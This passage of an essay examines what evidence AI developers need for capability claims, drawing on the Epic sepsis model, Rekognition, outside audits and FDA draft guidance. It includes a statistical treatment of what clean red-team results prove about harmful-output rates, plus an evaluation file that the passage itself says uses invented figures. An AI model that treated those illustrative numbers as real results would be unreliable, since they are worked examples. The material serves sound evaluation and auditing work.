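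Hospitals may also be better placed to test the product, since they know their own letters and patients, and they should try it locally before using it. But if a hundred hospitals each have to find out whether it works at all, they will repeat much of the same work, and some will skip it. Raji and colleagues mention a model from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time outside researchers found that its risk estimates were unreliable in other hospitals.

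Local testing is also easier when customers know the conditions of the developer's own tests. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, tried Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress, and the service falsely matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%, but the ACLU had used the default setting, and Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the setting. It makes sense for the developer to test the task and state the conditions, and for the hospital to check that its own conditions are similar.

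Finally, a test score can mislead people more than a modest description can. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90% for a capability it called "general". The score came from multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Grill argues that high scores are hard to challenge because they look certain, and suggests replacing the word "accuracy" with "test agreement".

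Percentages in advertisements can mislead, which is a good reason to use them carefully but not a reason to skip testing. A developer can describe the product in words and keep the figures in a file that customers can read. Modest words can mislead too. "Helps patients understand their letters" sounds more cautious than "92% accurate", but it claims an effect on patients that the developer may never have measured.

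### When developers test their own products

Grill's main objection is that companies with a stake in the result choose the tasks and the scoring, and outsiders often cannot verify what they report. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Critics pointed out that the data needed to check this was not available, so readers had to decide whom to trust. A lot of money can depend on such impressions. Google lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a mistake in a product demonstration.

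More testing would not solve this problem by itself. Grill expects that it might only produce more conflicting results, with companies on one side and critical researchers on the other. Documentation helps somewhat, because if a developer has to write down its plan before the test and record every run, an auditor can see whether the developer left out the wards where the product did badly.

Outside evaluation is a better answer. For example, Epoch AI's test of o3 let customers learn how the released model performed, not just the version OpenAI had previewed. Grill supports external audits but worries that companies will influence the standards auditors use. Companies may also treat outside researchers as unpaid testers, and fix or cover up embarrassing failures without addressing the underlying problems. Paid auditors also have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again.

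The discharge-letter developer could reduce these risks by letting an association of hospitals choose the auditor and paying a fixed fee in advance. The auditor should select the letters, test the version that customers will get, and be free to publish the result. Somebody would still have to decide what makes a summary good enough, and Grill rightly asks whom it should be good enough for. A pharmacist might approve a summary that a patient with little English cannot follow, so patients should help set the standard. Since this adds to the cost, it is reasonable to require an outside audit only for claims that could do serious harm if false.

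### Three positions and three claims

People who accept that evidence matters can still disagree about how much a developer needs. One position is that every capability claim needs a formal evaluation held to the same standard. Another is that the evidence required should increase with the strength of the claim and the harm a mistake could do. A third is that developers' only duty is honesty, so they may say whatever they sincerely believe. The table shows what each position would require for three claims.

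| Claim | Same evidence for every claim | Evidence scaled to strength and stakes | Honesty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can help with writing" | A formal evaluation | A short record of varied trials | Sincere belief |
| "Can summarise discharge letters for patients" | A formal evaluation of the same standard | A test on representative letters, a search for dangerous errors and a trial with patients | Sincere belief, even after one good letter |
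| "Cannot help build a weapon" | A formal evaluation of the same standard | Long and varied attempts by experts, outside review and stated limits | Sincere belief, even after a few failed prompts |

A developer that claims its product "can help with writing" needs little more than an honest belief that it can, because the claim is weak and users can read a draft and throw it away. A controlled trial would probably cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The developer would need better evidence to claim that the product improves students' grades, since users cannot see this for themselves.

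Honesty is not enough in the case of the discharge letters, because the employee who liked one summary may have sincerely believed that the model could do the task. A defender of the third position could reply that an honest developer also discloses its evidence, by saying, "We have tried this on one letter, and the result looked good." That would be fair to a hospital, which could decide to run its own trial. But the developer would then be claiming only that the model had done the task once. The scaled position also allows this smaller claim on the same evidence, so the two positions differ less than they appear to.

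"Cannot help build a weapon" is the hardest case for a single standard, because an evaluation that is adequate for most claims may be almost worthless for this one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a tester learns when a model gives no harmful answers. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers at a rate *p* or at half that rate. After *n* independent prompts without a harmful answer, the tester should multiply the odds of the higher rate by:

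Λ = ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^*n*

With 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test set, and a rate of 1%, Λ is about 0.07. The clean result therefore makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one. With a rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the tester has learned very little. Failures rarer than that could still matter for weapons, because an attacker can keep trying.

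Kaur also shows that better attempts can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a team of experts would get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure by the team lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence at a rate of 0.1%. The team's success rates are invented, so a developer would have to find out how good its own testers are.

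The scaled position gives the most sensible results for all three claims. Its main weakness is that somebody has to judge the stakes, and a developer has an incentive to call them low. The best reason to prefer a single standard is that nobody has to make that judgment.

Drug regulation offers a partial solution. In January 2025 the FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines, published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. A company would define the question the model is meant to answer, then the context in which it will use the model, and then the risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the strictness of the assessment, the performance criteria and the documentation should match that risk. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), the guidance was still a nonbinding draft in October 2026. The guidance does not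 cover advertising, but developers could follow the same order. A developer will find it harder to play down the stakes if it has to state them before it sees any results and get hospitals and patients to agree.

### An illustrative evaluation file

The file below is an example of what the discharge-letter developer might keep under the scaled position. Its entries and figures are invented, and no regulator has prescribed this format.

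| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Drafts plain-language summaries of discharge letters for adults who take up to ten drugs. A nurse must check every draft." |
| Plan of use | The nurse opens the letter in the product, compares the draft with the letter, corrects it and goes through it with the patient. |
| Version tested | The model version, checklist prompt, filters and settings that customers will receive |
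| Stakes | The worst foreseeable error is telling a patient to keep taking a drug that the doctor has stopped. Two hospitals and a patients' group agreed to rate this as serious. |
| Standard, set before the test | A summary must include every diagnosis, medication change and appointment, contain no false statement and meet a sixth-grade reading level. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate must lie above 90%. The rate of dangerous errors must be below 0.2%, with 95% confidence. |
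| Letters | 800 letters, drawn at random from a year's adult discharges at eight hospitals. The developer did not use them for training or to choose the prompt. The plan required separate results for patients who take more than ten drugs. |
| Scoring | Two pharmacists from outside the company scored each summary independently, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Results | 736 of 800 summaries succeeded (92%, interval 90.1% to 93.9%). The rate was 94% for patients taking up to ten drugs (639 of 680) and 81% for the others (97 of 120). |
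| Dangerous errors | Pharmacists found one in 3,000 further summaries for patients taking up to ten drugs, so the rate is below about 0.16% with 95% confidence. |
| Nurses' checks | In a rehearsal, nurses caught 45 of 60 dangerous errors that the developer had inserted. |
| Effect on patients | In a randomised trial with 400 patients, 78% of those who got a summary with their letter could name their current drugs a week later. Of those who got only the letter, 66% could. |
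| Known limits | The product often misreads scrambled tables. Nobody has tested it on children's letters or in languages other than English. |
| Interests | The developer paid for the tests. An association of hospitals chose the pharmacists and may publish the results. |
| Retesting | After any change to the model, the prompt or a hospital's letter format, and at least once a year |
| Sign-off | The names of those responsible and a date before the first advertisement, followed by any later complaints and corrections |

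In this example, the developer had hoped to advertise the product for all adult patients but narrowed the claim because the product did much worse on letters with more than ten drugs. The developer had identified that group in the plan beforehand, so it was not simply searching the results for a flattering subset.

A hospital can use the file to estimate its own risk, which it could not do with the 92% figure alone. If it discharges 10,000 patients who take up to ten drugs, as many as 16 drafts may contain a dangerous error. If its nurses catch three-quarters of those errors, as they did in the rehearsal, about four will reach patients. The hospital can then compare that risk with what happens when patients misunderstand the original letter.

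If each full check takes 20 minutes and each search for dangerous errors takes five, the pharmacists would need almost 800 hours, about five months of one person's work. A large developer can easily afford that. A small one could stop after 200 letters and advertise only that pharmacists approved, say, 184 of 200 summaries, adding that the test was too small to rule out rare but dangerous errors.
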